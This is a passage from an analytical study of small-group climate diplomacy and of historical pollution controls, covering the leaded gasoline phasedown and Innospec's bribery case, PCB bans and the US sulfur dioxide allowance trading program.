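China's cumulative emissions were 41 percent of the European Union's in 1992, when governments signed the climate convention, and had passed the EU's by the end of 2023, according to Carbon Brief's *China’s emissions have now caused more global warming than EU*. Developed countries' share of past emissions depends heavily on the starting date and the gases counted. Beynon, Wickstead and Veale (2026) found in *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* that the 42 countries the convention classes as developed emitted 62 percent of carbon dioxide since 1850, excluding land clearing, but only 36 to 39 percent of all greenhouse gases since 1990, including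 land clearing.

A group of the largest emitters would have much the same members whether chosen by current or historical total emissions, but its members would disagree about who should cut most. Ranking countries by emissions per person would produce a different group. Qatar emits 54.8 tonnes per person, a hundred times as much as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but it is too small for its membership to make much difference.

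### The case for small groups

In 2009 Moisés Naím, then editor of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, argued in the article "Minilateralism" that talks among nearly 200 countries had stopped producing results. He proposed inviting "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". For climate change, he said, this meant about 20 countries, which then produced 75 percent of emissions. He acknowledged that other countries would object to being left out, but said they could join later.

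Part of his argument is that agreement gets harder as the number of parties grows. The climate convention has 198 parties, which makes 19,503 possible pairs with something to settle between them, compared with 190 pairs among twenty parties. The convention also decides by consensus, so a few governments can block a text that everyone else accepts.

The political scientist David Victor made a more detailed case in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011). He thought climate diplomats had relied too heavily on the model of earlier environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, which had universal membership and binding limits. A government can't know its emissions ten years ahead, because they depend on economic growth and fuel prices, so Victor wanted governments to promise policies they could carry out. He proposed starting with about a dozen large emitters. Each would say what it would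 do alone and what more it would do if others acted too.

Suppose one country would cut its emissions by 100 million tonnes alone, or by 150 million if a second country also cut more. The second would cut 80 million alone, or 130 million if the first cut more. A deal would raise their combined cuts from 180 million tonnes to 280 million. Two governments can negotiate and check such a deal fairly easily, but 198 would struggle to.

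Under either argument, states still have an incentive to stay outside and benefit from the members' cuts. The economist William Nordhaus addressed this in 2015 with a model of a "climate club", whose members would adopt a common carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. In the model, even small tariffs led to a large and stable membership. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade, but only in ozone-depleting chemicals and related products. A tariff on everything a large country exports would be a much more serious step, and the country could retaliate.

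### The objections on fairness

The political theorist Robyn Eckersley argued in a 2012 article in *Global Environmental Politics* that the countries with the largest emissions are not the ones with the most to lose from climate change. If they negotiate alone, they can settle for a level of warming that they would survive but a low-lying island would not. She still saw a role for small groups, and proposed a council within the UN climate convention that would represent the countries most responsible for climate change, those most able to act on it and those most vulnerable to it.

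At the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, about 28 governments drafted an accord, and the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the final version among themselves. The accord set a limit of 2°C of warming, although many vulnerable countries wanted 1.5°C. Tuvalu's negotiator compared the money on offer to "30 pieces of silver". Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela and a few others refused to adopt the text, so the conference only "took note" of it.

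Six years later, every country took part in negotiating the Paris Agreement, which included an aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Their inclusion changed the agreement's wording but has not produced the emissions cuts needed to meet that aim. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports the UN's conclusion that warming will now exceed 1.5°C whatever governments do. Eckersley's objection is therefore stronger on fairness than on results.

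A practical objection is that even a perfect agreement among the top ten emitters would not cover the remaining 30 percent of emissions. Politicians in many smaller emitters say their country causes "only 1 percent", but *'We're only 1% of emissions'*, from the British think tank ECIU, found that the countries where people make this claim together emit a fifth of the world's carbon dioxide.

### What the groups agreed

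States have tested the idea through six groups or deals since 2006. The emissions shares below are all for 2025, so they differ from the shares when each group formed or deal was made.

| Deal | Members | Share of emissions | Commitment | Checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific Partnership, 2006–2011 | Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea, United States; Canada from 2007 | 55 percent | Joint technology projects | None for emissions | Members' total emissions rose |
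| Major Economies Forum, from 2009 | 16 countries and the European Union | 73 percent | Recognized a 2°C limit | None for emissions | No measurable cut |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Five countries settled the text; over 140 later supported it | 52 percent for the five | Self-chosen targets for 2020 and $100 billion a year for poorer countries | National reports, with some international review | Mixed |
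| US-China announcement, 2014 | United States, China | 41 percent | US emissions 26–28 percent below 2005 by 2025; Chinese carbon dioxide to peak around 2030 | Each country's own statistics | US missed its target; China may have peaked early |
| Global Methane Pledge, 2021 | More than 150 countries | About half of methane | Joint 30 percent cut in methane from 2020 to 2030 | National estimates, with some satellite data | Emissions still near record levels |
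| Climate Club, 2022 | The G7 rich democracies, then 36 members at its full launch in 2023 | 21 percent for the G7 and European Union | Cooperation on cleaner industry | None for emissions | No measurable cut |

The Asia-Pacific Partnership was the weakest of these deals. The American and Australian governments promoted it when neither had ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Companies and officials from the member countries worked together on steel, cement, coal and other industries, but nobody had to emit less. Some projects may have saved energy. Without a target or an agreed forecast, though, there was no way to tell what the partnership had achieved.

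The Major Economies Forum included nearly all the countries Naím wanted. Its leaders recognized the 2°C limit in July 2009 but could not agree on a goal of halving world emissions by 2050, because developing members feared it would restrict their growth. Negotiating in a smaller group did not remove that disagreement, since the governments that disagreed most were all members.

The Copenhagen Accord led to numerical pledges. The United States offered to cut its emissions to about 17 percent below 2005 levels by 2020. It met that target only because of the pandemic, since its 2019 emissions were about 13 percent below 2005 levels. China promised to cut carbon dioxide per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent and reported doing so early. This kind of target allows total emissions to grow. If emissions per unit of output fall by 45 percent while the economy triples, total emissions rise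 by 65 percent (0.55 × 3 = 1.65). Rich countries first provided the promised $100 billion a year in climate finance in 2022, two years late.

The 2014 announcement is probably the best evidence for small-group bargaining. The two largest emitters announced targets together for the first time, a year before Paris, which made it harder for other countries to wait for them. The Paris Agreement also kept the announcement's format by letting every country choose its own target, as the Copenhagen Accord had. This fits Naím's hope that a small deal could lay the foundation for a wider one.

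The announcement's effect on emissions is much harder to establish. By 2025 American emissions were only about a fifth below the 2005 level. China's emissions barely changed in 2025, and CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) projects that its fossil carbon dioxide emissions will fall by 0.9 percent in 2026. If 2025 turns out to be the peak, China will have kept its promise several years early. But it might well have done the same without the announcement, because it also had a large solar, wind and battery industry to promote and had long wanted to import less oil.

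The methane pledge has the opposite problem from the early groups, with many members but too few of the largest emitters. The ten largest emitters cause about 70 percent of methane from fossil fuels, according to GreentechLead's *Global Methane Emissions Remain Near Record Highs in 2025 Despite Climate Pledges*. China, the largest, and Russia, the third largest, have not joined. The pledge also sets only a collective target, so no member can be said to have broken it. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that national plans, if fully carried out, would cut methane by about 8 percent by 2030, far short of the pledge's 30 percent target.

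Germany's original 2021 proposal for the Climate Club was closer to Nordhaus's idea. Members would share a minimum carbon price and protect their industries against imports from countries without one. The United States had no national carbon price and was unlikely to get one through Congress. The club that emerged compares ways of measuring emissions from steel and cement and helps poorer members find money for cleaner plants.

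### Few governments, many emitters

When DuPont's managers decided to stop making CFCs, they could close the company's own plants. A president who promises to cut emissions controls very few of the sources, so legislators have to pass a law, the courts have to uphold it, and companies and households have to bear the cost.

An American president can promise emissions cuts that depend on measures Congress or the courts later block. President Obama made his Copenhagen offer while the Waxman-Markey bill was before Congress, and the Senate abandoned the bill the following year. His 2014 promise, part of a deal with China, relied partly on new limits on emissions from power stations. The Supreme Court suspended those limits in February 2016 and they never took effect, so the American government could not carry out its side of the deal even while it wanted to.

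The United States is not unusual in this. Only seven G20 members are likely to meet their 2030 targets with existing policies, and nine are likely to miss them, according to UN findings reported in Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. The nine include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, which all have capable civil services.

A deal among a few states was enough to regulate CFCs because each state also had few producers and a cheap solution. A few states also account for most greenhouse gas emissions, but each faces a large problem at home. The number of emitters explains only part of that problem, since a government can tax fuel suppliers instead. Getting a legislature to accept the cost is harder.

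### When a large state leaves

Olson expected large members of a small group to carry more than their share of the cost. The United States, the largest historical emitter, has repeatedly declined to do so in climate policy. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. President Trump withdrew the country from the Paris Agreement in November 2020, President Biden brought it back in February 2021, and Trump withdrew it again in January 2026. Evans reported that the administration also announced plans that month to leave the climate convention itself, which the Senate had approved in 1992.

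The United States could leave the Paris Agreement easily partly because Obama had joined it without asking the Senate, where it would almost certainly have failed. His successor therefore did not need the Senate to withdraw. Skipping legislative approval makes deals between leaders quick to reach but also short-lived.

The direct damage from the American withdrawal is limited. The UN estimates that the withdrawal and the policies that came with it will add about 0.1°C of warming, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. American emissions rose by 131 million tonnes in 2025, 35 percent of the worldwide increase. Other large emitters show little sign so far of taking the withdrawal as permission to emit more, since Indian and European emissions fell slightly that year. But a single year is weak evidence, and the database's latest revision changed its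 2024 figure by 563 million tonnes, more than the whole worldwide increase in 2025.

A withdrawal harms a small group more than a large one. A deal between the two largest emitters, China and the United States, would end if the United States left. The Paris Agreement kept nearly all its other members after losing the United States, which produces 11 percent of global emissions, and no country followed the first American withdrawal. Wide membership makes an agreement slow to negotiate but probably also harder to destroy.

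Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from fuel statistics even after it withdraws from a climate deal. In 2025 the American government asked the UN to remove American data from its annual report, and the UN refused. NPR's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026) reported that the 2026 edition carries a statement that the United States does not endorse its conclusions, and that the administration would not take part in November's climate conference in Turkey. Other governments can therefore see what the United States emits, but they have no agreed way to respond.

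### China, the United States and the European Union since 2023

The United States and China made their last substantial climate deal, the Sunnylands statement, in November 2023. They agreed to restart a joint working group and to include all greenhouse gases in their 2035 targets. China had previously set targets mainly for carbon dioxide. The Biden administration published the American target in December 2024, a month before Trump took office and began to withdraw from the Paris Agreement.

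The European Union then tried to take over the American role. In July 2025 it issued a joint statement with China promising that both would submit economy-wide targets for 2035 before the 2025 climate conference, and both did. China pledged to cut emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak. European officials had wanted a much larger cut, but Dawn notes that China tends to set modest targets and exceed them. Even a 7 percent cut from a peak of about 16 billion tonnes would be 1.1 billion tonnes a year, slightly more than Japan emits.

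The European Union has less to bargain with than the United States had, because it causes only 5.8 percent of emissions. Its main leverage is access to its market. In January 2026 it began applying a carbon charge to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizer and a few other goods, although importers will not pay until 2027. An exporter whose own government charges for carbon can deduct what it has paid, which gives China a reason to raise its domestic carbon price and keep the revenue. China objects to the charge as a trade barrier, but in November 2025 it joined the European Union and Brazil in a new group that aims to make members' carbon markets more compatible, without requiring a common price or limit.

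## Leaded gasoline and PCBs, two products with few makers

CFCs had few makers, but most of their users could also do without them fairly cheaply, so we can't tell from their phase-out which factor mattered more. Two other products had even fewer makers. Four companies made all the lead additive for American gasoline, and one made nearly all American polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oily liquids used mainly in electrical equipment. If having few makers were enough, both should have been easier to control than CFCs. Yet leaded gasoline for cars stayed on sale somewhere in the world for 48 years after American regulators first acted against it, and much of the PCB stock is still in use or storage.

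### Four makers and 154 buyers

From the 1920s, refiners added lead compounds, chiefly tetraethyl lead, to gasoline because this was the cheapest way to raise its octane rating. The rating measures how well a fuel resists "knock", or igniting too early in the cylinder. Cars emitted the lead in their exhaust. Lead lowers children's intelligence and raises adults' blood pressure.

The lead additive business began as a monopoly. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to exploit their patents, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's decision *In the Matter of Ethyl Corporation, et al* (1983). DuPont, which then controlled General Motors, made the additive for Ethyl and began selling its own in 1948. Two smaller companies, PPG and Nalco, entered in the 1960s.

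| Layer | Number in the United States in the 1970s |
|---|---|
| Makers of the lead additive | 4 |
| Refining companies that bought it | 154 |
| Refineries (1973) | 268 |
| Registered motor vehicles | roughly 130 million |

In 1974 DuPont had 38.4 percent of the market for lead antiknock additives, Ethyl 33.5, PPG 16.2 and Nalco 11.8, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *E.I. du Pont De Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C* (1984). Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,000, somewhat higher than in the American CFC-11 market. DuPont had the largest share of both markets.

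Even the biggest customers struggled to get a better price. Exxon asked all four makers for bids four years in a row, and each time all four quoted their list prices. The FTC ruled that some of the makers' practices, such as giving extra notice of price increases, unfairly weakened competition. The appeals court overturned the ruling in 1984. It found no collusion and thought that a few sellers of identical products in a shrinking market would naturally follow one another's prices. Refiners didn't much mind, because the additive was a tiny part of the cost of a gallon of gasoline.

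### How the United States removed the lead

American regulators acted against leaded gasoline partly to protect catalytic converters, which car makers were about to install to clean up exhaust gases. Lead ruins the converters, so in 1973 the EPA ordered filling stations to offer unleaded gasoline from July 1974. The new cars had fuel inlets that accepted only the unleaded nozzle.

To protect public health, EPA also told refiners to reduce the average amount of lead in all their gasoline. Ethyl and other additive makers sued. A panel of federal judges struck the limits down, but the full court upheld them in 1976. After several postponements, they took effect in October 1979. By then new cars were already shrinking the market for the additive, and its use fell from more than a billion pounds in 1974 to about 400 million in 1980.

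According to Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, the limits came close to being abandoned in the early 1980s, when President Reagan's administration considered relaxing them. The additive makers argued that leaded gasoline was disappearing anyway, and small refiners complained that they could not comply in time. But several large refiners had already bought the equipment to make high-octane fuel with less lead, and realized they would do better if the limits stayed and their smaller rivals lost their exemptions. *Leading the Charge*, a study of the politics of the episode, also gives weight to public opinion, which was firmly against relaxing the rules. New evidence of harm to health also came out in 1982, and EPA tightened the limits instead.

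| From | Limit (grams of lead per gallon) | Gasoline counted |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5, with looser limits for some refineries | All gasoline |
| November 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded only |
| January 1996 | Ban for road vehicles | |

EPA based the steepest cut, from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.1 within a year, on a cost-benefit analysis that showed unusually large net benefits. It expected the cut to cost refiners $608 million in 1986 and to bring benefits of $7.8 billion. About three-quarters of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, which EPA could estimate only roughly. Without them, the benefits were still about three times the cost. Wilson (1985), in *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action*, wrote that the cut would spare 172,000 children from harm in 1986.

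By then the additive makers and the small refiners were the only opponents left. PPG's recent exit had left only three makers, each with a great deal to lose, which Olson thought would make a small group powerful. They still lost, probably because they no longer had the refiners' support, which they needed. Refiners could make up most of the missing octane by changing their own processes, so they had little reason to defend their suppliers. Unlike DuPont with CFCs, the makers also had no major replacement to sell.

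Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that the limits on refineries accounted for about 36 percent of the fall in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. The rest came mostly from drivers replacing their old cars.

### Trading lead between refineries

The 1982 rules let refineries trade lead allowances. Suppose the limit is 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, and a modern refinery makes 10 million gallons of leaded gasoline at 0.8 grams per gallon. It uses 8 million of the 11 million grams it is allowed. An older refinery makes 5 million gallons at 1.7 grams per gallon, so it uses 8.5 million grams but is allowed only 5.5 million. If it buys the modern refinery's spare 3 million grams, the two together use exactly what the rules permit. Allowances sold for just under 1 cent a gram at the time, so the older refinery would pay a little less than $30,000.

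In 1985 EPA also let refineries save unused lead rights for later, which it called banking. A refinery could make gasoline with less lead than the limit allowed that year, then use the saved rights to exceed the much lower limits of 1986 and 1987 while it installed new equipment. Refineries banked rights to 10.6 billion grams of lead, more than the 9.1 billion EPA had expected. The price of lead rights rose to 2 to 5 cents a gram.

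Traded rights covered about 7 percent of the lead that refineries used in mid-1983 and more than half by the spring of 1987. Economists estimate that trading saved hundreds of millions of dollars, but the amount is uncertain because nobody kept full records of prices. Small refineries mostly bought rights. EPA ended trading and banking after 1987, several years before Congress set up a larger trading system for sulfur dioxide.

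### How refineries cheated

Each refinery reported to EPA every quarter how much lead it had used and how much gasoline it had made. A refinery that used too much lead could hide it by under-reporting the lead or over-reporting the gasoline. For example, suppose a refinery put 1.5 million grams of lead in a million gallons of gasoline. That is 1.5 grams a gallon, which is over the 1.1-gram limit. If the refinery reported making 1.5 million gallons, the same lead would come to 1 gram a gallon and appear legal.

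Lying about lead purchases was risky for refineries because so few companies made the additive, and those companies reported their sales to EPA. *Vehicle Emissions* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, compared the two sets of figures for 128 refineries. Of these, 80 reported buying the same amount that the makers reported selling them, 37 reported more and only 11 reported less. EPA officials thought most of the differences arose because buyers and sellers recorded the same shipment in different quarters.

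Gasoline had no such bottleneck, and more of the enforcement cases involved misreported gasoline than misreported lead. In the worst case that GAO described, employees of one company overstated gasoline production for a year, which hid about 300 million grams of excess lead. At 1.1 grams a gallon, hiding that much lead would require reporting about 270 million gallons that were never produced. The company discovered the fraud and reported it. The Department of Energy collected its own production figures from refineries, which could have exposed false reports, but it refused to give them to EPA because they were confidential.

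EPA had expected to supervise about 250 refineries, but its rules treated anyone who added something to gasoline as a refiner. Large filling stations found they could earn lead rights by adding alcohol. A station that mixed 1,000 gallons of alcohol into leaded gasoline could count 1,000 more gallons under the limit without adding any lead. At 1.1 grams a gallon, it gained rights to 1,100 grams of lead, which it could sell for $22 to $55. By early 1986 there were about 600 of these blenders.

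EPA was not ready when the number of companies sending it reports rose from about 400 to about 900 in the first half of 1985. One employee checked the reports by hand, and two part-timers entered them into a computer. GAO found errors in 35 percent of the reports it sampled, and about half of the faulty reports came from blenders. Some companies sold rights that did not exist, and the buyers could resell them before anyone noticed.

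Most of the violations came from many small offenders, not the few large ones the agency had planned to police. At first the agency looked for inconsistencies in the reports, and through 1986 it issued 71 notices of violation with proposed penalties totaling $17.8 million. It began auditing suspect refineries in 1985 but had audited only four by June 1986. In 1987 it issued 17 notices with proposed penalties totaling more than $54 million, over ten times as much per case.

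Most of this trouble arose because EPA regulated the refineries rather than the additive makers. It could have given the three remaining makers a shrinking quota, as it did with the five CFC makers in 1988, and let the refineries bid for the additive. EPA would then have had to monitor three companies instead of 900, although those three might have profited from the higher prices that scarcity caused.

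### One supplier for the rest of the world

As the American market shrank, the makers of lead additive kept selling it abroad, and their number kept falling. In 1993 the British company Octel had about 60 percent of world sales and Ethyl about 30 percent, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of The Associated Octel Company Ltd* (1998). Ethyl then agreed to stop making the additive and closed its plant in Ontario, and Octel agreed to supply Ethyl with a limited amount each year to resell. The FTC charged that this agreement restrained competition and raised prices.

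In 1999 Octel bought one of its last two rivals. The FTC allowed the purchase on condition that Octel kept supplying the rival's American distributor for 15 years. Octel later renamed itself Innospec, and by 2010 it was the only maker of tetraethyl lead in the world.

In principle, a harmful product is easiest to stop when only one company makes it. Refiners in the 1970s kept only about ten days' supply of the lead additive, because it is poisonous and can explode, so a halt in deliveries would soon have affected filling stations. Another company might have started production, since the American appeals court saw no technical barrier, but the FTC thought a new maker was unlikely in a declining market.

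No treaty limited the lead additive, and countries that had banned leaded gasoline at home did not stop companies from exporting the additive. Britain banned leaded gasoline for ordinary cars in 2000, but Octel went on selling the additive abroad. The Montreal Protocol had closed a similar gap for CFCs by limiting production as well as use. Type Investigations (2000) accused the remaining sellers of planning to supply poorer countries for as long as it was profitable.

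### Bribery in Indonesia and Iraq

Indonesia had planned to stop using leaded gasoline in 2000 but kept buying the additive for about five more years. Innospec admitted paying officials there about $2.9 million to secure sales. According to a company note quoted in Peeples (2014), the delay had been worth $277 million in sales to Innospec, which had supplied Indonesia with 28,390 tons since the start of 2000.

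Innospec paid or promised at least $4 million in kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq for contracts under the United Nations' Oil for Food program. It then bribed oil ministry officials to keep getting orders, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Innospec Inc. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges and Defrauding the United Nations*. One $150,000 payment was meant to keep MMT, a rival additive that contains manganese instead of lead, out of Iraqi refineries. The SEC's *Innospec, Inc* (2010), a summary of the U.S. securities regulator's complaint, alleges that the company paid to make sure MMT failed a 2006 field test.

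The regulator counted about $6.3 million in bribes paid and another $2.9 million promised, in return for contracts that brought in $177 million in revenue and $60 million in profit. Innospec made more than $9 of profit for every dollar it paid in bribes. The revenue figure covers both countries but is lower than the company's own figure for Indonesia alone, presumably because the regulator included only the contracts it tied to bribes.

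Innospec pleaded guilty in the United States in March 2010, as did its British subsidiary in London the same day. The companies agreed to pay a total of $40.2 million, about two-thirds of the profit, because they could not afford more. The British judge said that the British share of the fine, $12.7 million, would have been "wholly inadequate" if they could have paid more, as Mondaq reports. He said this partly because some of the bribes were intended to delay a ban on the additive. Four former executives were sentenced in 2014, three of them to between 18 months and four years in prison, according to Chemistry World's *Three jailed over corruption to prolong sales of fuel additives*.

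It is hard to say how much longer Indonesians breathed lead because of the bribes. In its note, the company attributed the delay to "a number of reasons", and a country cannot give up the additive until its refineries can replace the octane or it imports unleaded fuel. But being the only seller clearly made bribery more attractive. If ten companies had sold the additive, one that paid to delay a ban would have kept the market open for the other nine as well. As the only seller, Innospec kept the whole benefit, which makes it the extreme case of Olson's reasoning about the group member with the largest share.

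### The partnership that ended leaded gasoline for cars

The campaign against leaded gasoline focused on the countries that bought it. In 2002 UNEP began hosting the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, which brought together governments, oil companies and campaign groups. According to UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign*, 117 countries still used leaded gasoline then, and the partnership helped 86 of them stop. The partnership had no power to ban the fuel, so it had to persuade governments one at a time.

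Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded gasoline in 2006. According to Atieno, the last countries to stop included Afghanistan, Algeria, Iraq, Myanmar, North Korea and Yemen. War or sanctions had disrupted most of these countries. Algeria was most likely late because its state-owned refineries needed new equipment to make high-octane gasoline without lead. Its last stocks ran out in July 2021, and UNEP (2021) announced the end of leaded gasoline for cars the following month.

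Bribery therefore explains only part of the delay. The payments that prosecutors uncovered concerned two countries and had stopped by 2008, but Algeria kept selling leaded gasoline for another 13 years. The larger failure was that the few governments with a factory making the additive did not regulate it, so the partnership had to persuade more than a hundred governments.

### Leaded aviation fuel

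Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded gasoline. In 2010 Innospec was also the only company making the lead additive for aviation fuel, according to AIN's *Former Tetraethyl Lead Exec Settles Bribery Case* (2010). Because other fuels contain so little lead, these aircraft now cause around 70 percent of American lead emissions to the air.

Lead is hard to remove from aviation gasoline because about 30 percent of the American piston fleet needs 100-octane fuel. Those aircraft fly the most and burn some 70 percent of the gasoline. An engine that knocks in flight can fail, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve any replacement fuel. In 2022 it approved one unleaded fuel for all piston aircraft engines, but few airports sell it, and some manufacturers and owners have doubted that it suits every aircraft. A 1,000-gallon tank at a small airfield usually holds one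 kind of fuel, so offering both leaded and unleaded fuel is hard.

A 2024 US law requires airports that sold leaded aviation fuel in 2022 to keep it available until the end of 2030, or until they offer an approved unleaded fuel that nearly all piston aircraft can use. Congress feared that pilots might otherwise use the wrong fuel or find none. The government and the industry aim to end the use of leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030.

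### Monsanto and the American ban on PCBs

Cars stop emitting lead within weeks once refineries stop adding it to gasoline, but PCBs can stay in equipment for half a century. PCBs hardly burn, withstand heat and conduct electricity very poorly, so manufacturers filled transformers and capacitors with them. Manufacturers also used them in paint, sealants, hydraulic fluid and carbonless copying paper. PCBs accumulate in body fat and can cause cancer and harm the developing brain.

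Monsanto was practically the only American maker of PCBs from 1935 until 1977. After scientists found PCBs in wildlife in the 1960s, the company stopped selling them between 1970 and 1972 for paint, paper and other "open" uses, from which they escape easily, but continued to supply makers of sealed electrical equipment. American output fell by about half. Monsanto also required its remaining customers to cover it against legal claims over PCBs.

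As the only maker of PCBs in the United States, Monsanto could change the market there very quickly. If it had had competitors, any company that stopped selling PCBs for paint and paper would have risked losing those customers to the others. But Monsanto also decided which uses to keep, and it kept the ones for which customers had the fewest alternatives.

In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which named PCBs and banned their manufacture from 1979. Monsanto, the only maker, had already stopped by then and had little reason to oppose the ban. The government needed no quotas, trading or quarterly reports to enforce the ban on production. The act still let owners keep PCBs in sealed equipment, because replacing every transformer at once would have been enormously expensive.

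Other countries had their own PCB makers, usually one or two each, including Bayer in West Germany, Prodelec in France, Caffaro in Italy, Kanegafuchi in Japan and state factories in the Soviet Union. Japan stopped production in 1972, the large western European makers stopped in the 1980s, and Russia stopped only in 1993. The world made roughly 1.3 million tonnes of PCBs, about half of it at Monsanto's American plants. Monsanto's exit removed the largest source, but other makers continued for up to 16 more years.

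### The PCBs that remain

The environmental chemist Lisa Melymuk and her colleagues estimated that more than 10 million tonnes of material containing PCBs still existed in 2022. That is several times the weight of all the PCBs ever made. The total is so large because PCBs spread when technicians service transformers with shared pumps and hoses. Oil is usually treated as contaminated at 50 parts per million, so one kilogram of PCBs can contaminate 20 tonnes of oil. Nobody can tell which transformers are contaminated without testing them.

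The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, sets deadlines of 2025 for taking PCB equipment out of use and 2028 for dealing safely with the waste (Harte, 2025, *Environmentally sound management of remaining PCBs in line with the Stockholm Convention*). Countries have promised only to make "determined efforts" to meet both deadlines, so a country that misses one has not necessarily broken the treaty. The United States has never ratified it.

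No one knows how many countries met the 2025 deadline. In December of that year, a working group was still preparing the convention's progress report. When governments met earlier in 2025, they urged one another to compile inventories of their PCBs and keep them current, which suggests that many did not know what PCBs they had. In 2022, Melymuk and her colleagues judged that at most 30 percent of countries were on course to meet the 2028 deadline.

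Power companies, which own much of the electrical equipment, can recover some of the cost of replacing an old transformer because a new one wastes less electricity. PCBs in sealants, paint and cable coverings are much harder to find, because they are scattered among schools, apartment blocks and bridges whose owners may not know they are there.

The owner often has to pay for disposal, decades after the maker took its profit. Harte describes attempts to find other funding, including selling carbon credits for the energy that new transformers save, but credit prices are about 100 times too low to cover the investment. A new international program to eliminate PCBs has started with six African countries, and each must first complete an inventory. Juergen Voegele, a vice president of the World Bank, said in 2025 that there were good examples of how to deal with PCB liquids but that too little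 was known about how to fund this on a large scale (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

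## Sulfur dioxide from power plants

Lead additives and PCBs were products, so a regulator could have started with the factories that made them. Sulfur dioxide from power plants is a byproduct of burning fuel that contains sulfur, much as carbon dioxide forms from the carbon in fuel. In the air, sulfur dioxide turns into sulfuric acid, which can fall as acid rain hundreds of miles away, and into fine particles that shorten people's lives.

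Unlike carbon dioxide, American sulfur dioxide came mostly from one kind of source. Power plants emitted about 70 percent of it in 1985, nearly all from coal. The rest came from smelters, paper mills, diesel engines and many boilers. Joskow and Schmalensee (1998), in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, explain that nobody seriously considered including these other sources in the acid rain program of 1990, because they were smaller and more varied than power plants and there were no systematic records of their individual emissions.

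The 1971 federal limit on sulfur dioxide applied only to new power plants, which gave companies a reason to keep old ones running. By 1985, units that did not meet the limit emitted 83 percent of the industry's sulfur dioxide. To meet local air standards, companies had also built more than 400 tall chimneys, which spread the gas over other states.

### How the acid rain program worked

Congress set a goal of cutting yearly emissions by 10 million American tons (907 kilograms each) from the 1980 level. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered 263 of the dirtiest generating units, at 110 plants run by 61 companies, according to *Lessons Learned from SO2 Allowance Trading* (Stavins 2005). Companies volunteered another 182 units, often because doing so earned them extra permits. In 2000 the program expanded to nearly all power plants that burned fossil fuel. EPA puts the total at more than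 2,000 units, while *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins 2012) gives about 3,200. Together these units were allowed to emit 8.95 million tons a year, half of what power plants emitted in 1980.

Each permit, called an allowance, covered one ton of sulfur dioxide. The government gave nearly all of them away, based on how much fuel each unit had burned from 1985 to 1987. The first-phase formula was 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu of heat, so a unit that had burned 40 trillion Btu a year got 100 million pounds, or 50,000 allowances. From 2000, the basic rate for such a unit was 1.2 pounds, or 24,000 allowances. Companies could trade allowances or save them for later, as refineries had done with lead rights.

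Instruments in each smokestack measured emissions continuously. After the year ended, a company had 30 days to buy any allowances it lacked, as EPA's *1996 Compliance Report* (2015) describes. EPA then deducted one allowance for every ton emitted. A company without enough allowances owed $2,000 for each excess ton and had to make up the excess with further cuts later. EPA did not have to prove intent or negotiate a settlement, as it had been required to do with refineries that cheated on lead.

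A company could not save allowances by letting its monitor fail, because EPA also deducted allowances for estimated emissions when data were missing. The estimates can be high. A Texas plant reported about 17,000 tons for 2025, almost four times its 2024 figure. Reilly (2026), in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*, quotes the owner as saying that its monitoring system had broken down and that EPA's rules had made it report more than it emitted.

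### One plant's choice

A company could clean its exhaust, change its coal or buy allowances. The Energy Information Administration's *The Effects of Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments* (1997) gives average costs for 1995. Cutting emissions by a ton cost $322 with a scrubber, which sprays the exhaust with a limestone mixture that absorbs the gas. It cost $167 with low-sulfur bituminous coal, the type most eastern plants were built for, and $113 with coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana, including changes to the boiler. Illinois Power emitted 110,925 tons more than its free allowances covered and spent about $18.5 million a year, mostly on additional allowances, which implies a price of roughly $167 per allowance.

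At those prices, a plant that emits 80,000 tons and has 50,000 free allowances would face these yearly costs. In this example, either kind of cleaner coal would cut the plant's emissions by 60 percent, and a scrubber would cut them by 95 percent.

| Choice | Tons removed | Cost of removal | Allowances | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy allowances only | 0 | 0 | Buy 30,000 for $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
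| Powder River coal | 48,000 | $5.4 million | Sell 18,000 for $3.0 million | $2.4 million |
| Low-sulfur bituminous coal | 48,000 | $8.0 million | Sell 18,000 for $3.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Scrubber | 76,000 | $24.5 million | Sell 46,000 for $7.7 million | $16.8 million |

Doing nothing would cost $60 million in fines, and the plant would still owe the 30,000 tons. The scrubber is cheaper than buying allowances only if the allowance price rises above $322. Some forecasts had put the price as high as $1,500, which helps explain why some companies built scrubbers anyway.

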